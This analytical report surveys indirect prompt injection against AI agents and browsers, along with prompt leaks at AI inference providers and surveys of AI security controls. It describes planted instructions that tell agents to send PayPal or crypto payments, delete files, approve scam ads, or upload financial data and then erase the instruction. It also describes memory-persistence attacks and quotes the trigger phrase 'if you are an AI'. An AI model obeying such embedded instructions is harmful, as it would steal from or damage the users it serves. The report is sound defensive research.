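Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn its advice. In its 2026 guide to managed browsers, it predicts that by 2028, 25 per cent of organisations will use at least one to supplement their existing tools for secure remote access, up from about 10 per cent, as summarised in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026). An organisation can use a managed browser and still block AI browsers it does not control. According to Google's *Complimentary 2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026), the guide also covers a shift towards AI-specific security features.

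Blocking a browser by name has become less useful. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that OpenAI planned to retire Atlas on 9 August. OpenAI is replacing it with a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, which can log in to accounts and download files, and a separate browser on OpenAI's servers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) says that some of Atlas's features would also move to a Chrome extension. An organisation that blocked only Atlas would still need to decide what to do about ChatGPT and Chrome.

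Borah recommends giving the agent a separate browser profile without access to email, source code or the controls for cloud services. The agent could still summarise a Reddit page, but it couldn't take a login code from Gmail because no Gmail account would be open in that profile. It also couldn't help the employee with any account left out of the profile.

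## Google's scan of the web and other counts of real attacks

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far, which shows that such attacks are possible but not how often criminals try them. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of the public web for indirect prompt injections. It found pranks, advertising and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them crude. Security companies have since reported sharp increases, but their figures count suspicious text, not successful attacks.

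### How Google searched

Google used Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Most are static pages such as blogs and forums, including readers' comments.

Google's early searches for telltale phrases returned mainly research papers, teaching material and security articles, which are harmless but quote the same phrases that attackers use. For example, *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, quotes many attacks and has a notice near the top telling AI agents not to follow them. A simple phrase search could flag both the quotes and the notice.

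Google narrowed its results with three filters. A program first picked out pages with phrases common in known injections, such as "if you are an AI". Google's model Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed Gemini's results and could remove false alarms, but they would never have seen an attack worded in an unfamiliar way.

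Google did not publish how many pages each filter removed, but Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give numbers for a similar search. They searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. They confirmed 12,075 of these (43 per cent) as instructions meant for AI systems.

### What people had planted

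Many of the injections Google found were pranks, such as invisible text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful background, which Google considers benign. Others told assistants to recommend their business over its competitors, and one elaborate example seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Other sites tried to keep AI agents away, usually by asking them to leave, but one sent them to a page that never finishes loading, to waste their resources.

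Google classed two kinds of injection as malicious. A small number were meant to steal data, but the example Google published was a website author's experiment. Others were instructions for the assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Researchers had published effective methods of stealing data in 2025, but Google found no significant use of them.

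Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It published only the relative change, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google expects more and better attacks because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to automate their work. Google sells AI systems, so it benefits if customers believe the risk is under control.

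Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. This excludes most social media, which Google plans to study separately. The archive also excludes emails and private documents, so the scan would have missed attacks like EchoLeak, however common they were.

### How rare the injections are

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers, all academics except one who is independent, have no evident product to sell.

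They then added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows what the injections seemed intended to do. Some had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make an AI system fail or produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
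| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft were aimed at the developer's instructions to the model, and the other four at other secrets. Website operators had planted 81 per cent of the injections in Common Crawl on their own sites. Fewer than 2 per cent were in comments or other material from users, which is where Brave put its attack on the Comet browser. Much of the conflict is between website owners and the companies whose programs collect their pages.

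Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest, at 3.9 per cent, when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, which removes the formatting that shows a passage is hidden. When given plain text, small models followed 8 per cent of the instructions. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

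These rates apply to summaries by models without tools. Some of the low rates are misleading because the longer page formats were often too long for a model to process, so it failed before it could follow any instructions.

### Forcepoint's ten cases

Forcepoint, a company that sells web filtering, published its own findings in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live websites and notes that Forcepoint's product blocks them. It does not say how many pages the company examined, so the ten cases show that such pages exist but not how common they are.

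Some of the ten would be serious if an agent obeyed them. One contained complete steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another directed donations to a payment link. A third was a command to delete what may have been a directory of backups.

Others look like jokes. One page contained an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another had one to keep inserting the word "cows". On a third page, the injection was labelled "AI funnies". Sewani interprets the label as cover in case somebody inspects the code, but the owner may just have thought it was funny. The page with the request for a secret key also had an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking contests, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

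Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites points to organised tools, while Google thought it was mostly seeing individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95 per cent of injections. But the most common template only asks for random numbers, and reuse could also come from people copying each other's jokes. Another template, which sends users to a particular website, accounts for 1,262 injections, all on one host.

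Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he doesn't report any agent carrying one out. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered both reports, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps, though only one page in 124,000 contained one.

Two other security vendors have found pages with a clearer criminal purpose. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text instructing an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that Zscaler had found hidden text designed to make AI agents send cryptocurrency.

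### Check Point's fivefold increase

Check Point, another security company, sells protection for AI systems and can measure what passes through it. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of everything observed in May. That implies a share of about 0.2 per cent in March. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed broadly flat.

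The figure is a share of the prompts that Check Point observed, but the company doesn't say how many there were. It labels the figure a "median detection rate" in its chart without explaining what the median is taken over. It also inferred indirect injections from length, because injected text usually arrives inside a long document or web page, while a person typing an attack tends to write something shorter.

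The rise could reflect more attacks or a change in what people give their agents to read. Check Point notes that prompts grew longer as agents took in more web pages and documents. Some of that material will quote injections without being an attack, like the security articles that filled Google's early results. Check Point does not report how many of its detections were false alarms, and with detection rates below 1 per cent, even a small false-alarm rate could account for much of the total.

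Check Point also uses stronger language in a press release than in its online summary. In the summary, it says the pattern suggests that indirect injection is becoming "more operationally relevant". In the press release, it calls the rise consistent with "a routine attack path". Its full report cites the 15,387 injections from Khodayari and colleagues and Forcepoint's ten cases as support, so the report and these two sources are not three independent signs of the same trend.

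### Injection tools for sale

Some criminals expect indirect injection to become useful. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. Sellers also plan to put injections in online advertisements, so that an agent could encounter one on an otherwise legitimate website.

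The calendar tool is the most worrying of these because a calendar program may add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, and an assistant asked about the day's meetings would then read the attacker's text as part of the agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the text contained instructions for the assistant to upload financial data and then delete those instructions. The PDF tool looks less reliable because in one sample it put the instruction in a part of the file that an agent might never process.

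Proofpoint found advertisements and samples but does not say how many buyers or victims there were. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the tools to wider attention in August, but it draws on Proofpoint's research and is not independent evidence. Criminals also oversell their products to one another. Check Point Research reports that the market for "dark" chatbots, which have no safety rules, grew and then shrank as buyers found them technically weak.

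Although Proofpoint sells protection against indirect injection, it says it has not seen attackers use hidden text regularly or on a large scale. It thinks they have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. Its account carries some weight because its main business is email security, and Google's data doesn't include email.

### What attackers have done and what researchers have shown

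In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has developed into a way of running malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, some of which an attacker can skip or combine. Their 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026 are mostly demonstrations by researchers. The table below uses their stages and separates those demonstrations from evidence of real use, including evidence from outside the paper.

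| Stage | What happens | Evidence of real use | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | Probably the bug report at Cline; planted web pages show only attempts | EchoLeak and many others |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it should refuse | The Freysa game, described below | Most of the 36 cases |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model look for useful files and tools | None known | One test, in August 2024 |
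| Persistence | Instructions survive into later sessions | Companies planting favourable notes about themselves in assistants' memories | ChatGPT's memory, in September 2024 |
| Command and control | The attacker keeps sending new instructions | None known | ChatGPT in October 2024; Microsoft Copilot in January 2026 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other systems or users | Probably at Cline, through a shared cache | Morris II, a self-copying email, in March 2024 |
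| Action on the objective | The attacker steals, destroys or misuses something | The unauthorised Cline release; Freysa's prize money | Theft of data from many products |

Check Point Research describes Microsoft's evidence that hidden instructions can have a lasting effect on an assistant. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links containing hidden instructions. When a user clicked one, the instructions directed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These were ordinary businesses seeking better recommendations, but a criminal could use the same method to plant more harmful instructions.

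In the ChatGPT demonstration of command and control, researchers also used memory, storing an instruction that made ChatGPT keep checking a web page for new orders. This let them change the attack after it had begun. Morris II spread by getting email assistants to copy its text into outgoing messages, where other people's assistants would read it.

Brodt and colleagues say in their abstract that at least 21 of their cases go through four or more stages, but in their introduction they give the number as 15. Their table of cases supports the higher figure. They also find that attacks have grown from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five. This is good evidence that AI products now give an attacker more to work with, since researchers could not have attacked memories and tools that did not exist. It is weak evidence about criminals, because Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases.

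### Evidence of losses

Evidence of actual losses up to December 2026 is thin. According to Brodt and colleagues, the first real financial impact of promptware was the Freysa case of November 2024, in which someone persuaded an AI agent to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. But Freysa was a public game whose organisers invited players to pay for a chance to talk the agent out of its prize money. The attack was also direct, because the player wrote to the agent.

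The clearest criminal cases, including the attacks on Cline and on Anthropic's pipeline tool, involve software tools. Cline reported no access to user data. Check Point Research describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers put 44 malicious skills on the marketplace for OpenClaw, the personal agent. People downloaded them more than 12,500 times, and the skills installed a program that steals passwords and keys. The number of people who lost something is unknown.

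### Few attacks or poor detection

Counts of attacks on the public web seem to be low because there are few attacks, rather than because searchers miss most of them. Separate searches by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues found little attempted theft. Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub, which looked for hidden text instead of known phrases, also found few attacks. As Proofpoint points out, criminals also have the simpler option of deceiving people directly.

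These counts may well miss attacks on a particular company. Phrase searches miss unfamiliar wording and may miss other languages. EchoLeak and the attack on Cline both avoided obvious phrases. A website can also show its injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and give Common Crawl's crawler a clean page. An attacker who has found a method that works against one company's assistant has no reason to publish it on a website.

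Counts of losses may also be low because attackers try and fail. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret file from his OpenClaw agent by email. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 messages, and none got the secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions. If the emails had been independent attempts, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about one in 2,000.

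The challenge was easier than defending an ordinary inbox. Irarrázaval had told the agent exactly which file to protect. He had also told it not to reply to emails, so the attackers got almost no feedback. After about 500 messages, the agent noted in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. Irarrázaval also suspects that a smaller model would have done worse. Still, the result suggests that crude attacks of the kind Google found would rarely succeed against a strong model, even if many more people tried them.

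Companies that run AI agents can better measure real attacks, because they can check their logs to see what an agent read and what it did next. Google runs such agents, but its study counted only what people had written on web pages.

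## Two million bait prompts: what happened to secrets sent to AI services

Customers of an AI service can't check its logs to see who reads the text they send. In 2026 HD Moore's team at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, investigated from outside by planting bait secrets in about two million prompts and watching for anyone who used them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports that intruders had been copying prompts inside three companies that run AI models, and that resellers had read others through their own logs. Some of the leaked prompts carried a setting that was supposed to prevent anyone from storing them.

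### How a bait secret reveals its reader

A canary token is a unique fake secret, such as a password, web address or access key, that raises an alarm when someone uses it. It has no legitimate use, so anyone who tries it must have read it where it was planted or got it from someone who had. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the programs that collect web pages for AI chatbots.

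Moore's team sent its prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, the bait included keys to accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The keys worked, so a thief could log in and look around, but the accounts were empty and the team recorded every step. The team sent each secret only once, to one provider, so if somebody used it, the team knew which prompt had leaked and when and where it had been sent.

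### The companies between an app and a model

Many apps that offer AI features don't run a model themselves. They send the user's text to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers, and often use a router to choose one:

```
app or agent → router → reseller (sometimes) → inference provider → model's developer (sometimes)
```

OpenRouter, a large router, offers more than 600 models from more than 80 providers, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). Customers connect once and can then switch between models or let OpenRouter pick the cheapest or fastest provider. Some providers in turn forward requests to a reseller or to the company that developed the model.

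Encryption protects a prompt as it travels between two of these companies, but each company decrypts it before processing it or passing it on. Every company on the path can read the whole prompt and answer. An agent's prompt can contain far more than the user typed. Security Arsenal describes a researcher who put a decoy AI service on the internet and received a real coding agent's session, including the conversation, a list of files and the tools the agent could run on the developer's computer.

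Dragos found leaks at several points on the path:

| Point on the path | What it does | What happened to the bait |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Chooses a provider for each request | One router secretly forwarded some requests to a marketplace of resellers |
| Reseller | Sells access to models, often at the lowest price | Some sellers logged the prompts and tried the secrets in them |
| Inference provider | Runs the model | Intruders copied prompts at three providers |
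| Model's developer | Makes the model and may also run it | One Chinese developer's system opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models |

### Intruders at three providers

The earliest of the three break-ins dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew until the researchers told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest break-in in detail. During a few short periods in late October, the attacker took every request the researchers sent to one provider, along with the roughly 200 AWS keys in them. The provider had rejected some of those requests before any model ran, which suggests the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived.

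The attacker tried some keys within hours. Whoever held them listed the accounts' stored files, searched the places where AWS customers keep passwords, and tried to add new users, which could have let them keep access after the owner cancelled the stolen key. They also tried to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In all, the bait keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

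On 1 November the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing tool, but only to confirm that the keys still worked. A single rented server used secrets from two of the three providers, so one attacker seems to have been inside both.

The providers handled the bait alongside real customers' requests, so Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied the real requests too. This inference is reasonable because an attacker copying every incoming request could not have picked out the researchers' prompts in advance. But the bait cannot show how many customers had data stolen.

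### Resellers who read their own logs

On the marketplace Dragos studied, each request went to the reseller offering the model at the lowest price. A reseller could set a low price, turn on logging and read whatever customers sent, without breaking into anything. Dragos has not named the marketplace.

These sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. One seller, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts, typed login attempts by hand, and then tested several of the AWS keys from the same computer. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through the router that forwarded requests without telling its customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

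The team also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A customer would learn little of this from the router's list of providers alone.

A company that relays traffic between a customer and an AI provider can also change the answer on its way back. Coin Insider reports that in an earlier academic test of 28 paid and 400 free routers, one paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen routers touched AWS keys that the researchers had planted. Many of the routers came from online storefronts and public communities, so the results are weak evidence about established companies. But a coding agent may run what it receives, and the researchers found no mechanism in use that lets a customer verify that the answer is the one the provider sent.

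### Why zero data retention did not prevent the leaks

Zero data retention, or ZDR, is a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenRouter lets customers ask for it on each request and then uses only providers it lists as eligible. Rašić concludes from the Dragos results that the setting is "sort of a wish, not a hard rule".

This fairly describes the promise, but the leaks had different causes. In two of the three break-ins, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR. Even if a provider deletes a prompt as promised, an intruder can copy it when it arrives.

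In other cases a company failed to follow the setting, or may never have received it. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that ZDR binds only the company that receives the request, but the prompt may also pass through other companies.

The Chinese developer's system opened links from about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". This also happened when Moore's team used American providers that resold the developer's models. The team did not name the developer in its published results, but Dragos identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

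MiniMax said on 24 November that its security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked zero data retention (ZDR), and automatically opened some of those links to check for threats. The company said it had deleted the stored links and switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed. Apart from the opened links, it reported finding no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

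A security scanner could explain most of the link openings, but two other events need more explanation. After the openings stopped on 22 October, somebody tried to download private code collections mentioned in the prompts. Also, 24 days after the team sent one prompt, the secret link in it appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. MiniMax did not comment on either event, according to The News International.

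The evidence shows that a link from a private request was still available weeks later, but it doesn't show that the full prompt was. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so The Hacker News infers that whoever posted the full link was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. But MiniMax says it kept a log of links, and someone with that log could have posted the link without seeing the rest of the prompt.

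### How the companies responded

On 22 November OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also took 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model) off its zero-retention list. Some were removed only as a precaution, so not every removal reflects a proven leak. The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

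By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Dragos* that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether those providers are the three that had intruders.

Three inference providers published accounts of incidents:

| Provider | What it reported | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a credential that gave access to stored prompt samples | Three models, mainly on four days between 24 June and 14 July |
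| Phala | An attacker took over a server running without its full protections and could read requests during processing | One DeepSeek model, through OpenRouter, from 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | No dates given |

The largest theft took place in late October, which falls within Phala's dates. Dragos has not named the providers, so the overlap may be a coincidence. Novita's account shows how a customer's text can reach a company the customer meant to avoid.

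Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending requests to MiniMax. It also told users of three models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to cancel leaked keys and passwords. Together AI made zero retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

### How much the bait can prove

A used token shows that someone obtained the secret, but not always how. For example, Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the downloaded samples included five of the researchers' decoy credentials. The company had saved the samples for testing, and its agent then published the means to reach them, so nobody had to intercept live requests. An alarm from one of those decoys would have correctly pointed to Together AI, but might have suggested the wrong kind of break-in.

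Hidden forwarding causes a similar difficulty. If the researchers send a key to one company and that company passes it to another, either could be the source of the leak. Moore's team dealt with this partly by tracing routes, but the tracing was incomplete and left several hundred systems unidentified.

The bait could also have leaked from Dragos itself or from a router, but this is unlikely for the largest theft. The keys in that theft had all gone to one provider within a few short periods, whereas a leak of the researchers' own records should have exposed keys sent to many providers on many dates.

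The type of bait also matters. A scanner may open a link automatically, as MiniMax says its system did, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for an attempt to add users to somebody else's AWS account.

The study provides less evidence about the largest model developers. Constantin describes the three breached providers as hosting companies, and the findings do not show a break-in at a leading developer. Dragos says buying directly from a first-tier provider exposes data the least, although a breach or a data-sharing agreement could still expose it. The tests also recorded large American providers revisiting links after a request. One was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has to open links, but a visit that late means it had kept the address.

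A lack of alarms doesn't prove a provider is safe. A thief who wants business plans may ignore an AWS key, and one who suspects bait may leave it alone. The number of leaks Dragos detected is therefore a minimum. It also can't be used as a breach rate for the industry, because the team chose which services to test and a few of them could account for many of the two million prompts.

Dragos sells monitoring, threat intelligence and incident response to industrial companies, and its products include one for software supply-chain security, so it benefits if customers worry about suppliers. But Dragos's own account isn't the only evidence for the main findings. OpenRouter acted on them, Together AI found the planted credentials in its own leaked data, and MiniMax admitted opening links.

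Real customers' data has also leaked through such suppliers. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a second security incident at the provider Fireworks AI exposed customer data and some chats from Notion, a workplace app whose users may never have heard of Fireworks.

### Protecting prompts from the companies that carry them

Unlike prompt injection, these leaks don't depend on tricking a model. They can happen when the model works correctly or never runs, as with the requests that one provider rejected but the attacker still copied. Training a model to ignore hidden commands, or scanning for those commands with a filter, wouldn't prevent these leaks.

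The most dependable protection is to keep secrets out of prompts. An agent can use a database without seeing the password, because the program around the model can store the password and supply it when running the tool. The model's context then contains only the request and the result. Developers also have to check what else enters the context, because an agent may read a configuration file that contains a key, and an add-on such as an OpenClaw skill may include instructions that make the agent handle passwords carelessly. Keys that expire quickly reduce the damage if any still end up in the context.

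This does not help when the text itself is confidential, such as a contract or a medical history. The customer must then decide which companies may read it. OpenRouter's default setting allows providers that may store data, but a customer can exclude them and restrict requests to ZDR endpoints. Opting out of training is not enough, because a provider that doesn't train on prompts may still keep them. Dragos also recommends choosing providers by name, checking that the privacy settings change where requests go, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. According to Cornelißen, Dragos says some of the cheap capacity on those marketplaces runs on stolen keys.

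Vetting suppliers has limits. The three breached providers didn't know they had intruders, so they could have answered a customer's security questionnaire honestly and still given false reassurance. Customers may also lack the bargaining power or technical access to check companies further up the supply chain, according to a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI. And employers can't vet suppliers they don't know about, including those behind shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without approval).

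Customers can test suppliers by adding canary tokens to what they send and treating any use of those tokens as an incident. OpenRouter is adapting this test for regular checks of its providers. The method detects some leaks after they happen, which is better than learning of them from an outsider, as the three providers did.

Verifiable computing, often sold as confidential computing, aims to remove the need to trust the provider's staff. The model runs in a protected part of the machine that the operator cannot see inside. The hardware can also produce signed evidence of which software is running there, and the customer can check this evidence before sending anything. If only that protected area can decrypt the prompt, a reseller or router along the way cannot log a readable copy.

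The customer still has to trust the software inside the protected area. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran models on the company's servers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode. The protected area kept out the machine's owner, but the intruder was running code inside it. NEAR AI repaired the flaw on all its servers and publishes the code so that outsiders can inspect it.

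The remaining option is to run an open model on one's own computer, with free programs such as Ollama or llama.cpp. The prompt then stays on the machine unless the user chooses Ollama's cloud mode. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams, running a model locally makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

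## Surveys of how far security lags behind AI adoption

Security companies and public bodies often warn that organisations are adopting AI faster than they can secure it, and many advise them to slow down or attach conditions to each new use. This advice assumes that AI use is growing faster than security controls, that the gap causes breaches, and that slower or conditional adoption would reduce the harm, but surveys mostly address only the first assumption.

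### Whether use is growing faster than controls

Some surveys cover what organisations do, and others cover what they plan or how ready their staff feel. Cisco (2026), which sells networking and security products, asked about plans and readiness. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) asked whether organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* (2026) covers a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, covers a survey by Splunk, a monitoring company that Cisco owns. DSIT, the UK's technology department, collected official figures for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

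| Survey | Who answered | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Organisations, describing the start of 2025 | 83% planned to deploy agents; 29% felt ready | Plans and confidence |
| World Economic Forum | 804 people in 92 countries, August to October 2025 | 64% had a process for assessing AI tools, up from 37% | Reported practice |
| SANS | 536 practitioners and 57 senior executives | 78% used AI in their security strategy, up from 50% | Reported practice |
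| Splunk | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | 38% had no clear owner for monitoring AI | Reported practice |
| DSIT | UK businesses, August to December 2025 | 31% were using, adopting or considering AI; 24% of these had security measures for it | Practice mixed with plans |

Cisco's figures compare companies' plans to deploy agents with how ready they felt to secure them, and don't measure agents in use or controls in place. Cisco's *Agentic AI Infographic* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of organisations were running agents in production and gives security concerns as the reason. Many companies that felt unready may therefore have been delaying deployment.

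The World Economic Forum's result is more useful because it measures what organisations do, and it suggests that controls are catching up. In 2026, 40 per cent of organisations reviewed their AI tools periodically, 24 per cent assessed them once, and about a third still had no process. The question did not measure how good the existing processes were. More than 500 of the respondents were senior executives, who may know the official procedure better than they know what staff do.

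In the SANS survey, half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, but only 36 per cent of practitioners did. The survey included only 57 leaders, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Splunk's surveys suggest a similar split. In Cisco's *Agentic AI Takes Center Stage in CISOs' Path to Digital Resilience* (2026), nearly all of 650 security chiefs said they were responsible for AI governance and risk. Yet in Splunk's October survey, 42 per cent of IT and engineering staff said their main difficulty in monitoring AI was that another team was responsible for it.

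The 78 per cent in the SANS survey refers to security staff using AI in their own work, so it does not measure how quickly the rest of the business is adopting AI.

Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) finds from IBM's 2026 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* that controls became less common. Strict approval processes for AI fell from 45 to 38 per cent of organisations, staff training from 36 to 30 per cent, and audits for unapproved AI from 34 to 29 per cent. Of the six controls IBM measured in both years, only adversarial testing increased, from 22 to 25 per cent. The share of organisations with a finished AI policy fell from 37 to 32 per cent, but the share with no policy at all also fell, because more were still writing one.

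IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, and it used a new, non-random sample each year. A change of six points could therefore reflect a difference in who took part. The World Economic Forum's sample was not random either. Both studies show that many organisations lack basic controls, but their results differ on whether the situation is improving.

Official UK statistics suggest lower AI adoption than the vendors' surveys do. WiredGov's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* reports that almost half of businesses considered AI irrelevant to them. The summary *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* puts the share with AI security measures at 24 per cent, but some of the businesses this figure covers were only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet. The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026) found that 41 per cent of businesses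 handling digitised data used AI, rising to 82 per cent of large ones.

According to ONS, the UK's statistics office, the average number of AI technologies per business changed little between September 2023 and June 2026. But that measure can miss the changes that matter most for security. A company that connects its chatbot to staff email may still use the same number of technologies, but an attacker can now reach far more through the chatbot.

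### Shadow AI

Large businesses were much more likely than small ones to tell the ONS that they were unsure how many of their staff used AI. Some of this use is shadow AI, meaning the employer has not approved it.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) contains records of behaviour as well as survey answers. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, reports that 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on work devices (at least once every 15 days), up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Among AI users, 67 per cent used accounts that did not belong to their employer, down from 72 per cent. If these proportions apply to regular users, the share of all employees who regularly used outside accounts rose from about 11 to 30 per cent.

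Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) presents the 45 per cent as use of unapproved AI, but the report counts all regular use, "authorized or not". Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) gives the 67 per cent as a share of all employees, but it is a share of AI users. Employers do not always forbid outside accounts, but they have little control over what the AI company keeps.

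Verizon also used records from data loss prevention software, which detects sensitive material leaving a company. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious action by insiders in these records, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Staff most often submitted source code, and 3.2 per cent of the events involved research or technical documents. At the average company, more than 15 per cent of users had unauthorised AI browser extensions, which Verizon warns can collect the contents of internal web pages. These records are good evidence of exposure, but they don't show that anyone misused the data.

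In IBM's report, security incidents involving shadow AI affected 43 per cent of the breached organisations, up from 20 per cent, and about half of those incidents led to the loss or compromise of data. Better detection could explain part of the increase, though fewer organisations in IBM's sample were auditing for unapproved AI. Emerging Europe recommends looking for unapproved tools in network traffic, login records and expense claims, since a written policy will not show who is pasting customer records into a chatbot.

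### Whether the gap causes breaches

In IBM's sample, 21 per cent of organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13 per cent, and 92 per cent of those affected lacked proper access controls for AI. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), says these and related findings support the view that adoption is outpacing oversight.

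The 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Across all the breached organisations, 40 per cent applied access controls to AI, so up to 60 per cent did not. If both figures measure the same controls, roughly half of the organisations without an AI incident also lacked them. The difference between 92 per cent and about half suggests that controls help, but it could also arise because organisations that use more AI have more for an attacker to target, or because people asked about their controls after an incident may judge them more harshly.

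IBM also studied only organisations that had been breached, so its data cannot show how much missing controls raise the chance of a breach. The Cline case is better evidence of cause, because it shows how an agent's excess access could let a stranger run code.

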